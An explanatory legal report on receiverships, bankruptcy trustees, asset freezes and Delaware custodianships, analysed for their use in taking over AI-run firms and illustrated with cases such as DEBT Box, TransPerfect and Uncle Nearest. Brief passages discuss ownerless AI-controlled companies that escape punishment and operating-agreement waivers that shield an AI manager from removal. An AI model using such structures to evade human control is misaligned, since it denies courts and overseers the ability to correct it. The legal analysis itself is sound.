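# Receivers and court-appointed trustees as a way to take over an AI-run firm

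## Freezing, dissolving and taking over a firm

A court-ordered takeover is a remedy in which a judge puts a running business under a new human manager. American courts developed it for railroads in the nineteenth century and now use it on fraudulent investment schemes, insolvent companies and businesses whose owners can no longer agree. Judges can also freeze a firm's money or order its dissolution, which ends it as a legal entity. Past cases only partly show whether putting a new human manager in charge of an AI-run firm would recover more, and sooner, than a freeze or a dissolution. Those cases involve businesses that people ran, and nobody has reported a case in which a court took over a fully AI-run firm, so applying them to such a firm requires inference.

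### The first day

An imaginary catering company has eight employees and $60,000 in the bank, much of it customers' deposits. It owes wages on Friday, rents a kitchen, and has contracts for fourteen weddings, with food still to cook and balances still to collect. Lawyers call these executory contracts, because both sides still have substantial duties to perform. A judge has seen evidence that the manager is moving deposits into a personal account.

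An asset freeze is a court order that forbids moving money or property. Once the bank receives the order, it locks the account, so no more of the deposits can be taken. But the order doesn't put anyone new in charge, and the manager who took the money still has the kitchen keys, the booking calendar and the customers' phone numbers. The company can't pay its staff on Friday unless the judge has written an exception into the order, and a butcher who wants payment on delivery stops delivering. The wedding contracts remain binding, and the company begins to break them. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Manor Nursing Centers Inc*, which OpenJurist reprints, a trial court had frozen the assets of defendants in a share-sale fraud and named a trustee to collect the proceeds for investors. The appeals court cautioned in 1972 that a freeze can disrupt a business badly enough to ruin it, leaving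 investors less to recover.

Dissolution is the legal ending of a company, but it takes time. The company first goes through winding up, in which someone gathers the assets, pays the debts, closes the remaining business and distributes what is left. The caterer keeps its bank account open for these purposes but takes no new bookings, and most of its staff can expect notice. Someone has to decide whether to cook for next month's weddings or to refund the deposits and face claims for damages. By default that person comes from the company's own side, which is a problem if that side caused the trouble. Winding up need not mean closing the kitchen at once. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill for companies under AI management, would let a dissolved company trade for a reasonable time if that raises the value of its assets.

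The court's appointee arrives at the caterer with a court order, and the bank replaces the old manager's signature with the appointee's. The appointee changes the locks and passwords, tells the staff whom they now report to, and pays Friday's wages if there is enough money. Customers are told that their bookings will be honored, or that they may not be. In an emergency, a judge can make the appointment without warning the other side, according to an article in the National Law Review, so the old manager may learn of the order only when the appointee arrives. The contracts still bind the company, but the appointee gets some time to judge which are worth performing. In *Quincy, Missouri & Pacific R. Co. v. Humphreys* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court's appointee does not become liable for rent merely by taking possession of leased property, and has a reasonable time to find out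 what the lease is worth.

Courts often combine these remedies. The National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Federal Equity Receiverships* (2026) explains that an order installing a new manager commonly includes the power to freeze assets. A judge who dissolves a company can also appoint an outsider to wind it up. The useful comparison is therefore between a freeze or dissolution alone and an order that also puts somebody in charge of the business.

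### Why courts keep a business running

Suppose the caterer's vans and ovens would fetch $40,000 at auction, while a buyer would pay $150,000 for the working company with its staff, bookings and reputation. The $110,000 difference is the company's going-concern value, the amount an operating business is worth beyond what its assets would fetch separately. A takeover makes economic sense mainly when that difference is large and would be lost if operations stopped.

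Nineteenth-century railroads were the extreme case, since a hundred miles of track is worth little to anyone who cannot run trains on it. Lubben (2004), in *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory*, traces the practice to lawyers and bankers who saw that routine liquidation would destroy much of a line's value. Accounts of the first such reorganization usually point to a Georgia court that put the insolvent Munroe Railway under a receiver in 1846, and the method was generally accepted by the panic of 1857. In 1885 the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri told the receivers of the Wabash system to reduce service on a branch that could not cover its operating costs, from two trains a day to one or from one a day to one every second day, but to try to keep it open. The case for a receiver over New York's street railways, in a 1908 Supreme Court decision reprinted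 by FindLaw, was similar. Creditors' lawsuits threatened to break up the system, in which case passengers would lose their transfers on a single fare and the pieces would probably sell for far less than they were worth. But receivership did not always keep a railroad from failing again. Among the largest railroads of the period, Lubben found that those with a receivership before the First World War were more than two and a half times as likely to fail again after it. He attributes much of this to the heavy debts that the reorganizations left in place.

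### What changes hands

A small business owner usually owns the company, manages it and holds its property, so the three are easy to confuse. Ownership is the right to the profits and to whatever remains after the debts are paid. Management is the authority to make decisions, such as hiring, signing contracts, spending money and suing. Possession is physical or practical control of the property, such as holding the keys, the bank login and the account books.

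A takeover changes management and possession but not ownership. The *Practical Guide* in the National Law Review describes the attraction for lenders as "a change in control without ownership", because a bank can have a failing borrower's building under better management without foreclosing and taking title. The caterer's founder still owns the shares the day after the takeover, though they may turn out to be worthless. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* makes a similar division. It lets a court that has displaced a firm's managers later restore the firm to "possession and management" of its property.

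The company remains the same legal person throughout, with the same name, debts and contracts, but other people now exercise its rights. One of those rights is to keep its conversations with its lawyers secret, and a corporation's managers decide whether to give up that protection. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this decision passes to a bankruptcy trustee, even for conversations that the old managers had before the bankruptcy. According to a summary by Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court reasoned that the trustee is "merely a new form of management."

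A firm that keeps operating during the takeover may not continue afterwards. Many railroad receiverships ended with the sale of the whole line to a new company, which left the old company as an empty shell that still owed the unpaid claims.

### Who takes charge

The title of the person who takes over a firm depends on where their authority comes from. A receiver is a neutral person whom a court appoints to take control of property or a business, and who answers to the court for it. In an equity receivership, the court makes the appointment under its general power to grant fair remedies, often at a regulator's request. *10 Things to Know About Receivers*, a bulletin from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, says that the agency may suggest candidates but the judge chooses, and that the receiver is an officer of the court, not an employee of the agency. No comprehensive federal statute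 governs these appointments, so the judge's order sets the receiver's powers.

Bankruptcy has its own statute and its own officials. Filing a petition starts the case and immediately triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits, seizures and collection. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the firm's property. In Chapter 11, which is for reorganization, the firm usually keeps control of itself as a "debtor in possession". Justia's *Appointment or Election of a Case Trustee in Chapter 11* calls the appointment of a trustee in these cases "a rarity". The *U.S. trustee*, despite the name, is a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases and selects trustees but does not run the bankrupt firms.

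| Role | Who chooses the person | To whom the person answers | Usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | The judge, sometimes from names that a party proposes | The appointing court | Protect, run or sell the property, as the order allows |
| Custodian (Delaware) | The Court of Chancery, the state's business court | The Court of Chancery | Run a company, usually a solvent one, whose owners or directors are deadlocked |
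| Chapter 7 trustee | The U.S. trustee, from a standing panel; creditors may elect someone else | The bankruptcy court, under the U.S. trustee's oversight | Sell the property and pay creditors |
| Chapter 11 trustee | The U.S. trustee, after the court orders an appointment and subject to its approval; creditors may elect someone else | The bankruptcy court, under the U.S. trustee's oversight | Run and reorganize the firm |
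| Debtor in possession | No outsider: the firm stays in control, under managers its own board selects | The bankruptcy court, with duties to creditors | Run and reorganize the firm |
| New chief executive | The board, or the owners | The board; in Chapter 11 the court also supervises the firm | Manage the firm from within |

A new chief executive can change a firm as thoroughly as a receiver can, without any court appointment. John J. Ray III took over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX this way just before it filed for bankruptcy in 2022. A receiver can also stay on as a firm's manager after the receivership ends. *Adams v. Marwil*, a 2007 case from the federal district court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.), concerned Jeff Marwil, the receiver of the Bayou Group companies. When the companies entered bankruptcy, his role as receiver ended, but he continued to manage them under different rules, with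 the companies as the debtor in possession.

### Three kinds of AI-run firm

An AI-run firm is a legal entity in which an AI system makes the daily business decisions, whether or not humans own it. The Delaware draft would create a special form for such firms, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Its backers, writing in Fortune (2026), describe the AIC as a separate legal entity that can hold property and sue or be sued while an AI agent manages its day-to-day affairs. AI-run firms can also exist inside ordinary companies. For a court, these firms differ mainly in the humans behind the software.

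Some AI-run firms have an active human owner who watches the system, holds the passwords and can overrule or replace it. A judge can order this person to hand over control and can punish them for refusing.

Other AI-run firms have a passive owner, who is easy to name but takes little part. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, comes close. Its founders gave control to an AI model they call Luna and are free to "sit back and observe", according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). However, the parent company, Andon Labs, formally employs the shop's staff, according to Fortune (2026). A receiver for a shop like this would need an order that also covers the parent, or the staff might fall outside it. A passive owner might also have less information about the firm's accounts and suppliers than the software holds, so ordering the owner to cooperate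 could yield little information.

In the remaining case, the firm has no human owner. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how to create such a firm in four steps. A founder forms a limited liability company as its only member (owner), adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a piece of software determines, transfers the hardware and intellectual property to the company, and then withdraws. Matthew Scherer, a legal scholar, has objected that courts would not let the company continue once its last member had left. Bayern's reply includes a workaround in which two companies own each other. He also describes agreements that keep human owners on paper but require so many approvals that the owners can change nothing in practice. For a receiver, such a firm resembles an ownerless one. Even on Bayern's account, the state can sue to dissolve such a company.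 The Delaware draft would rule out the ownerless form for AICs, since an AIC without a member would dissolve.

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies without human controllers are a serious danger, partly because they would be harder to catch than human criminals and impossible to punish. The article warns about what the law permits and documents no working example. The inability to punish such a firm is a problem for all three remedies, because court orders work largely through people's fear of the penalties for disobeying them. When no human controls the firm, a judge has to rely on outsiders who do fear those penalties, such as banks, landlords and the companies that host the software.

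### Measuring a takeover

Three measures make the remedies comparable. *Time to control* runs from the first request to the court until a human manager can pay a bill, instruct the staff and stop transactions by the old management. The date of appointment is easier to find in court records, but it can come well before the manager has this control. *Assets secured* is the share of the firm's starting property, by value, that the old management can no longer move. *Contracts kept* is the share of live contracts that the firm still performs or a buyer takes over.

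A remedy can do well on one measure and badly on another. A freeze might secure the caterer's whole $60,000 in an afternoon, but the caterer might then lose every wedding within a month. A receiver might need a week to find all the accounts and still save ten of the fourteen bookings. According to the SEC bulletin, receivers are generally paid from the property in their care, so a fair count of the assets secured should subtract their fees.

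## When a court will remove a firm's managers

Someone must first persuade a judge to order the takeover. In the United States, they can seek that order under federal receivership, bankruptcy or state company law, each of which has its own rules on who may ask and what they must prove. Legislators and judges developed those rules to deal with human managers who steal, run out of money or quarrel.

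### Asking a federal court for a receiver

Jared Perez, a lawyer quoted in the National Law Review, says that "receivership is not a cause of action in itself." The applicant must first have a lawsuit about something else, such as fraud or an unpaid loan, and then ask the judge to appoint a receiver to protect the property while that lawsuit runs.

A private applicant for a receiver also needs a stake in the property, according to Stenger Law's *Receivership Sourcebook*. A mortgage lender has one, as does a creditor who has already won a judgment, but a supplier with only an unpaid bill does not. In *Pusey & Jones v. Hanssen* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an ordinary unsecured creditor could not get a receiver from a federal court, even though a Delaware statute let creditors of insolvent companies ask for one.

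Lenders with collateral often ask a court to appoint a receiver. The Tennessee whiskey maker Uncle Nearest went into receivership after defaulting on $108 million in loans from Farm Credit Mid-America, VinePair reports. Its ousted managers then filed for Chapter 11. A bankruptcy court threw out the filing in March 2026 because only the receiver could now decide to file, according to DLA Piper's *Receivership Order precludes whiskey maker’s effort to obtain bankruptcy relief* (2026).

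Even with a valid claim, an applicant has to explain why a milder remedy would not be enough. Judges look for evidence of fraud and a danger that assets will disappear. They ask whether an ordinary remedy, such as damages at the end of the case, would be adequate. They also consider how likely the applicant is to win and which side a wrong decision would hurt more. The National Law Review article adds that courts usually expect detailed sworn statements, because the order takes control of a business away from the people entitled to run it.

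The SEC can ask for a receiver without having a stake in the property. It does so to protect investors when it sues over violations of the securities laws. In *SEC v. Keller Corp.* (1963), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that preliminary evidence of fraud and mismanagement could justify a receiver without proof that the firm was insolvent.

Emergency orders are harder to get, and the courts disagree about how much harder. The SEC has relied on decisions that require it to show only that it will probably win and that the wrong is likely to happen again. The appeals court that covers Utah holds the agency to the test for private parties, who must also show that irreparable harm is likely, that the balance of harms favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. This difference nearly stopped the SEC's case against the cryptocurrency firm DEBT Box.

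### DEBT Box: a takeover on false statements

DEBT Box was the trading name of Digital Licensing Inc., a Wyoming corporation that sold crypto "node licenses". The SEC accused the project of defrauding investors of nearly $50 million, according to Fortune (2023). On July 26, 2023, the agency filed its complaint under seal and asked the federal court in Utah to freeze the defendants' assets and appoint a receiver before the defendants knew about the case.

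Chief Judge Robert Shelby heard the SEC alone two days later. He recounts in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (Shelby, 2024) that he was ready to refuse because the agency had argued only the easier test. Its lawyer, Michael Welsh, offered to cover the missing points immediately. After a recess, Welsh told the judge that the defendants had closed about 33 bank accounts in the last 48 hours. That suggested money was still leaving, and the judge later called it the most important evidence of irreparable harm. He granted the freeze and put a temporary receiver, Josias Dewey, in charge of DEBT Box and its affiliates.

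The judge renewed the freeze three times before anyone opposed it. On September 12 the DEBT Box defendants asked him to lift it, and the SEC's evidence came apart:

- The defendants had closed no accounts in the 48 hours before the hearing. The SEC's accountant had found 24 closed accounts in all, and banks had closed at least half of them.
- The SEC had told the court that another defendant, iX Global, closed its American accounts and removed $720,000. The bank had closed those accounts, and iX Global had deposited the money in a credit union in Sandy, Utah. The SEC already held the records showing this.
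- The last transfer to the United Arab Emirates that the SEC could identify dated from December 2022.

On October 6, seventy days after the first order, the judge lifted the freeze and ended the receivership, subject to a handover. The harm an applicant fears must be "certain, great, actual and not theoretical," he wrote. The SEC's enforcement chief, Gurbir Grewal, apologized in December and ordered training for the staff involved, Fortune reported. On March 18, 2024, the judge found that the agency had acted in bad faith and ordered it to pay the defendants' and the receiver's resulting legal costs. Schwartz (2024), in *Judge slams SEC for 'gross abuse of power' in crypto case, imposes sanctions*, called the penalty unprecedented. The costs came to more than $1.8 million, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (2024). The judge left the SEC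 free to sue again and took no position on whether DEBT Box had cheated investors.

The correction took ten weeks and depended on people at the frozen firms hiring lawyers and producing letters from their banks. An AI-run firm with an absent owner might have nobody to do that, so a mistaken order against it could last much longer.

### Trustees and involuntary bankruptcy

Managers lose control automatically in Chapter 7, but in Chapter 11 they stay unless someone wins a motion under section 1104 of the Bankruptcy Code. The U.S. trustee, a creditor, a shareholder or another party with an interest in the case can bring the motion.

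Section 1104 lets a court appoint a trustee on two grounds. The first is "cause", which includes fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement by the current management, whether before or after the bankruptcy filing. The second requires no wrongdoing, only that the appointment would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the bankrupt estate. The U.S. trustee must ask the court to appoint a trustee when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the firm's directors, chief executive or chief financial officer took part in fraud, dishonesty or crime in running the firm or in its public financial reporting.

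The Code doesn't specify how strong the proof must be, and courts disagree. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is well above the usual civil standard. It applied that test in *In re Marvel Entertainment Group* (1998) and still upheld the appointment of a trustee, because the comic-book company's new controllers and its lenders were too hostile to work together. In *Tradex Corp. v. Morse* (2006), a federal district court in Massachusetts required only that the grounds be more likely true than not, reasoning that Congress had not called for anything stricter. The difference matters most when the evidence is circumstantial. A creditor who suspects that an AI system misstated the accounts, but can't reconstruct how, might win under the Massachusetts approach and lose in Delaware.

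Judges rarely grant motions to appoint a trustee. They presume that existing managers know the business, while a trustee would have to learn it at the estate's expense. A board can also weaken a motion that relies on cause as its ground by replacing the managers before the hearing, since cause concerns current management.

All of this assumes that the firm is already in bankruptcy. Creditors can force it there with an involuntary petition under section 303. Normally three must file, and their undisputed claims must together exceed the value of any collateral by at least $21,050, the threshold since April 2025. If the firm has fewer than twelve eligible creditors, one can file alone. The caterer's butcher, its landlord and a couple owed a refund could file together. If the caterer contests the petition, they must prove that it is generally not paying its debts as they fall due, or that a receiver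 or similar official took charge of substantially all its property in the 120 days before the petition.

The firm's managers usually stay in place and keep it operating until the court rules on the petition, although in a Chapter 7 case the judge can install an interim trustee sooner to prevent losses. If the petition fails, the court can make the creditors pay the firm's legal costs, and it can also award punitive damages against those who filed in bad faith.

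### Delaware's corporation law

Delaware's Court of Chancery can act without a bankruptcy, and sometimes without any misconduct. Section 226 of the state's corporation law lets any stockholder ask for a custodian, or for a receiver if the company is insolvent, in three situations. The first is when the stockholders are so divided that they have failed to elect new directors. The second is when the directors are so divided that the board can't act, the stockholders can't end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. The third is when the company has abandoned its business without winding itself up. In the third case, the appointee can liquidate the company but cannot revive it, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Reviews Report of Special Magistrate Regarding Receivership* (2024).

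Section 291 lets creditors as well as stockholders ask the court to appoint a receiver for an insolvent corporation. Besides insolvency, the applicant has to point to special circumstances in which a receiver would do some good, as Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report* explains in its note on *Bighorn Ventures v. Solis*. The court refused to appoint a receiver in that case in December 2022, one day after the parties finished their submissions.

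In another case, filed in 2026, Melissa Brandao, the founder of an agricultural technology company called HerdDogg, asked the Court of Chancery to put the company into receivership, alleging that it was insolvent. The court recommended dismissing the request with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again. Law360's *Agtech Co. Beats Its Founder's Receiver Bid In Del. Court* reports that the court found her allegations of insolvency unsupported and her claims largely a repeat of a federal lawsuit that a court in Colorado had dismissed. That was apparently her suit against the investor Kevin O'Leary and others, which WDAY Radio's *Judge dismisses lawsuit involving North Dakota Wonder Fund, O’Leary* describes.

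Under Section 322, the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver for a corporation that fails to obey a Delaware court's order. A magistrate used this power against EpicentRx, which had repeatedly defied orders and left its penalties unpaid. The receiver's role was limited to collecting the money. Chancery Pulse's *This Period at a Glance* (2026) reports that a more senior judge nevertheless upheld the company's objections in April 2026, and the appointment did not stand.

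### TransPerfect: selling a profitable company

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992, while living together in a university dormitory. It grew to more than 3,500 employees. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe owned 49 percent and treated his mother's one percent as his own. The founders were also the only directors, so each could block the other's decisions, and they began doing so after their engagement ended. The trial court found that Shawe had secretly read Elting's email, and that the two had held up hiring, pay and acquisitions to punish each other.

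In May 2014 Elting asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to sell the company. Chancellor Andre Bouchard first appointed a lawyer, Robert Pincus, to mediate. When mediation failed, he ordered a sale on August 13, 2015, with Pincus as custodian and, in the meantime, third director. According to *Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017), the chancellor rejected doing nothing because the damage would have continued, and he rejected a permanent tie-breaking director because both founders were still fairly young and the court might have been tied to the company for decades.

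Shawe appealed, arguing that the statute did not let a court sell a solvent company over its owners' objections and that the chancellor should have tried milder measures. His mother argued that a sale might take her share unconstitutionally. On February 13, 2017, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them, by four votes to one according to Potter Anderson's *Shawe v. Elting*, a summary by Elting's law firm. The majority held that a profitable company can still suffer irreparable injury. Staff were resigning, big clients were worried, and the company had bought no other businesses since 2013, although acquisitions had usually supplied 16.5 to 20 percent of its annual revenue. The Shawes had raised their argument that the statute barred such a sale too late, but the majority still answered that a custodian must normally continue the business "except when the Court shall otherwise order."

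Pincus's bankers approached about 97 possible buyers. By mid-November 2017 the highest headline offer, $925 million, came from H.I.G., an investment firm that owned TransPerfect's main competitor. Shawe was offering $710 million, but with so few deductions that the owners would have received nearly as much after tax as from H.I.G. Pincus persuaded Shawe to raise his offer to $770 million for the whole company, so Shawe agreed to pay $385 million for Elting's half, or about $287 million after tax. Three days after Pincus signed the agreement, H.I.G. returned with an offer worth roughly $7.5 million more to Elting, but the agreement barred Pincus from pursuing it.

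Elting now opposed the sale she had asked for. She argued that Pincus should have sought the court's help against Shawe's interference and dealt with H.I.G. In a separate lawsuit, she claimed that Shawe's conduct had cut the price by more than $200 million. Bouchard rejected her objections on February 15 (*In re TransPerfect Global, Inc.*, 2018), and the state supreme court affirmed the decision on May 3.

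Court awards show only part of the cost. Shawe had to pay $7.1 million for misconduct during the litigation. The custodian won $3.2 million in fees in 2021, according to Justia, and a later Delaware Court of Chancery opinion mentions $5.25 million already awarded, which may include some of the same money. TransPerfect puts the cost at $50 million over nearly ten years, but it was disputing the custodian's bills when it gave that figure.

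The company survived intact, and the founder whom the court had sanctioned ended up owning it. A custodian who has to maximize value sells to whoever makes the best offer. The buyer of an AI-run firm could likewise put the same software back in charge, unless the court's order prevented it.

### A solvent, law-abiding firm with an AI manager

Suppose a Delaware corporation pays its bills, keeps honest books and obeys its regulators. It has one human owner and human directors, as Delaware requires, but they leave daily decisions to an AI system. A worried supplier or public official wants a person in charge instead.

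| Route | What the applicant lacks |
|---|---|
| Receiver at a regulator's request | A violation of law, and evidence that assets are in danger |
| Receiver at a lender's request | A default |
| Involuntary bankruptcy | A general failure to pay debts |
| Chapter 11 trustee | A bankruptcy case in which to bring the motion |
| Section 226 | Divided owners or directors, or an abandoned business |
| Section 291 | Insolvency |
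| Section 322 | A disobeyed court order |

None of the grounds for removing a firm's managers applies merely because an AI runs the firm. No court is known to have ruled on such a firm, but the grounds all depend on what a company has done or the state it is in, not on what kind of manager it has. An applicant could argue that software can empty an account in seconds, but the judge in DEBT Box wanted evidence that money was actually moving.

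Small changes in the facts would make some of these routes available. A lender could write its loan so that handing management to an AI system counts as a default, then sue on the default and ask for a receiver in that suit. If the firm entered bankruptcy for unrelated reasons, the second ground in section 1104 would be the most promising, since it requires no misconduct. Creditors could argue that a debtor in possession owes them duties and that no human manager is there to perform them. The incompetence ground would require a record of bad decisions. Directors who had stopped supervising the software altogether might face a suit for breach of duty, and the plaintiff could ask for a receiver in that suit too.

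Getting a custodian appointed would be simpler still if two equal stockholders disagreed about keeping the AI system and therefore failed to elect directors. Either could apply under section 226 without proving any harm, and the firm's profits would be no defense. Only a stockholder can apply, so outsiders do not have this option.

Sections 226 and 291 apply to corporations, but the ownerless firm that Bayern describes is a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners can waive some of their rights to go to court in advance. Chancery Pulse reports that in April 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a petition to dissolve an LLC called KBA Wurzbach Portfolio because its operating agreement had waived the right to seek dissolution. A founder could draft a similar waiver to protect an AI manager from later challenge, but it would not bind a regulator or a creditor who had never signed it.

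## What a takeover order transfers and whom it binds

A judge who replaces a firm's managers must do so in a written order, and the receiver can do roughly what the order allows. Two orders show the usual contents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze* (2025) put Stephen Donell in charge of American Tax Service without warning its owners. The state of Nevada and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, had accused the firm, a tax-debt business with offices in Las Vegas and Los Angeles, of posing as a tax authority in threatening letters. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order Appointing Receiver* (2022) covered StraightPath, a group of funds that sold investors stakes in private companies. The SEC had asked for a receiver, and the defendants negotiated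 the terms.

### The clauses of an order

The StraightPath order dismissed the funds' directors, officers and managers. The Nevada order instead let Donell remove any director, officer, employee or agent. At an AI-run firm, dismissing the directors would remove people who had left the business to the software. The software holds no office, so it would keep whatever access it had. A careful drafter would name the software and withdraw its authority to sign, spend and give instructions for the company.

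Both orders gave the receiver the firm's property and records, wherever they were. Donell could collect reserves that payment processors were holding, redirect the mail and change passwords. In StraightPath, the court took "exclusive jurisdiction and possession" of the assets, so anyone who seized them would be interfering with the court as well as the receiver. A court filing from a more recent receivership, published by Stretto (2025), repeats that wording.

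The two receivers had different spending powers. Donell could hire lawyers and accountants as he saw fit, but he needed the judge's approval to pay most debts older than the order. The StraightPath receiver needed approval for each professional he hired and for any payment or transfer above $10,000. Neither order mentions borrowing. A receiver who needed a loan to meet payroll would probably have to ask the judge for approval, if only because a lender would want it.

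Both receivers could sue to recover the firm's property, but the StraightPath receiver needed permission before suing the individual defendants. Large sales usually need approval too. In May 2026, the receiver of the whiskey maker Uncle Nearest filed a letter of intent to sell nearly all the company's assets to an unnamed investment firm. The sale requires court approval, according to VinePair's *Uncle Nearest Receiver Looks to Sell Brand*.

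A ban on interference protects these powers. The Nevada order barred the defendants, and anyone else served with a copy, from conducting the firm's business or disposing of its assets.

The receiver reports to the judge. At StraightPath, the receiver, Donell, had to file a first account within 30 days and another after every quarter, listing cash, property, creditors and legal claims and recommending whether to continue. He also had to post a $25,000 bond. His appointment would end after fourteen days unless the judge extended it, and the judge set a hearing for the thirteenth.

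### Uncle Nearest and the power to file for bankruptcy

Uncle Nearest's founders, Fawn and Keith Weaver, argued in August 2025 that an injunction would protect their lender well enough without a receiver. Judge Charles Atchley partly agreed, but he predicted in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2025) that the two sides would return to court whenever something unexpected happened. A receiver could react immediately, whereas the court had taken more than two weeks to decide the request for a receiver.

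His order gave the receiver, Phillip Young, exclusive use of "all the powers of officers, directors, members, and/or managers". Moore's *Receiver named in Nearest Green case* reports that the Weavers had publicly preferred Young to a rival team from Texas. They could keep marketing the whiskey under his supervision. In December the judge struck out a court filing the Weavers had made as the company's majority directors, according to The Lynchburg Times' *Judge strikes Directors’ filing, clarifies Receiver’s authority in Uncle Nearest Case*.

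On March 17, 2026, Fawn Weaver had Chapter 11 petitions filed for the company and two affiliates. She then told her 305,000 Instagram followers that the receivership was over, according to Billionaires.Africa (2026). Young said dozens of calls and emails from confused customers, distributors and staff followed within hours. He asked for sanctions that evening.

The bankruptcy judge, Suzanne Bauknight, dismissed the case two days later. In *Supplemental Memorandum Opinion on Motions to Dismiss*, Bauknight (2026) explained that if she had waited, she would have had to let the company spend cash and pay wages immediately, which would have put Weaver back in control.

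Weaver's lawyers had a respectable argument, because in the federal circuit that includes Tennessee, appointing a receiver and forbidding interference does not normally stop managers from taking their company into bankruptcy. Bauknight held that this order was different because it gave the managers' powers exclusively to the receiver. The order also expressly let Young file a bankruptcy petition, so the company could still use bankruptcy if he chose. In Whittaker Clark & Daniels (2025), another federal appeals court had let a board file for bankruptcy over a receiver's objection. The order there gave the receiver control of the assets but did not displace the board.

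Uncle Nearest appealed the dismissal of its Chapter 11 case, according to Cameron (2026) in *Whiskey Co. Appeals Receiver Win On Ch. 11 Dismissal*. In a separate case, a bankruptcy court applying the law of the western states also dismissed a petition filed by a displaced manager. Duane Morris' *Bankruptcy Court Holds That Receivership Order Divests Debtor's Manager of Authority* reports that the court would have accepted the petition if the receiver had filed or approved it. Judge Atchley refused in May to end the Uncle Nearest receivership. The Spirits Business' *Court says Uncle Nearest was 'haemorrhaging money'* (2026) puts the company's average loss before the takeover at $134,999 a week. Young, the receiver, has fired both founders, The Spirits Business reports.

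Exclusive wording would matter even more for Bayern's ownerless company, whose operating agreement puts software in charge. If an order gave a receiver only the company's assets, someone could argue that the agreement still governed everything else. The order should therefore transfer every power that the agreement gives to members, managers or software.

### Property elsewhere, state law and outsiders

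The United States has 94 federal court districts, and a firm may have property in several. Under *28 U.S.C. § 754* (FindLaw), a receiver must file the complaint and the appointment order in each district where the firm has property within ten days of being appointed. A receiver who misses a district loses control of the property there. A companion statute, section 1692, then lets the appointing court summon people in the districts where the receiver has filed.

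Most judges let a receiver who misses the ten-day filing deadline start a new ten-day period by having the appointment confirmed, according to Stenger Law. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Equity Service Corp* (1980), available on OpenJurist, a receiver missed the deadline in a dispute over leases. The appeals court held that a later filing could restore control if nobody else's rights had suffered in the meantime. This flexibility would help a receiver who does not yet know where a cloud company keeps an AI-run firm's servers.

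The National Law Review's *The Nuts and Bolts of a Federal Equity Receivership* (2025) explains that a state court's receiver has no such procedure and usually needs another case in each additional state. Even a federal receiver may need a foreign court's help with property abroad.

A federal receiver who runs a business must obey state law as its owner would, according to *28 U.S.C. § 959*, as published by FindLaw. A caterer's receiver, for example, needs the same food permits as the old manager. If one of the caterer's delivery vans hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the receiver without the appointing court's permission, because GovInfo's text of the statute allows such suits over how the receiver carries on the business. Most other suits against a receiver need that permission. Nearly all courts have limited this exception to federal receivers, according to ECJ's *The Exception to the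 Barton Doctrine Contained in 28 U.S.C. § 959(a)*. A receiver who left an AI system dealing with customers would presumably be responsible for the system's legal violations.

Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone acting in concert with them, once they have actual notice. The notice can be informal. The Nevada order allowed service by email and treated delivery to one branch of a bank as delivery to the whole bank. A bank that reads the order and still lets the old manager withdraw money risks punishment. The injunction does not bind a butcher who stops delivering for his own reasons, because he is not acting in concert with the parties.

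Both orders also imposed duties on outsiders. In Nevada, banks, payment processors and "Electronic Data Hosts" (businesses that store electronic information) had three days to provide a sworn list of what they held. The judge relied partly on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to make their jurisdiction effective.

### Stopping other lawsuits

Bankruptcy's automatic stay takes effect without a judge's order, but a receiver gets a similar stay only if someone asks for it and the judge includes it in the order. The Nevada order barred lawsuits, liens, foreclosures and bankruptcy filings against the firm, but not criminal cases or regulatory enforcement, which the automatic stay also largely exempts. DLA Piper reports that the injunctions in the Uncle Nearest order were meant to work like the automatic stay and that acts in breach of them would be void.

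Ignorance of the stay matters more in a receivership than in bankruptcy. A landlord who changes the locks on a bankrupt tenant violates the automatic stay even without knowing of the petition, and may have to reverse the lockout. A landlord who has not heard of a receivership order is hard to punish for violating its stay, so the receiver has to notify people quickly. The judge can also tailor a receivership stay. The StraightPath stay suspended time limits on the funds' own claims against outsiders and let litigants ask for an exception on three business days' notice.

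### Turnover, legal secrets and contempt

Turnover is the duty to give the receiver the firm's property and the means of using it. The Nevada defendants had to surrender keys, codes and passwords immediately and provide financial statements within five days. In the StraightPath case, banks could not keep deposits to cover what the funds owed them. A letter is often enough to get money from a bank. Gray Reed's *Seventh Quarterly Report* describes a receiver who sent banks the order, asked for the money and deposited what arrived in a new account. The same receiver subpoenaed related companies, business partners and vendors.

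Like bankruptcy trustees, receivers often take control of the company's legal privilege, which keeps its conversations with its lawyers secret. In DailyDAC's *Receivership Appointing Orders*, the lawyer Jared Perez tells receivers who are refused files by the company's former lawyers, "You are now the law firm's client." The StraightPath defendants, however, negotiated a clause that barred their receiver from reading or disclosing older privileged material without the judge's permission. Such a clause could seriously hamper the receiver of an AI-run firm. If the system had stored legal advice among its ordinary records, somebody might have to filter those records before the receiver could use them to run the business.

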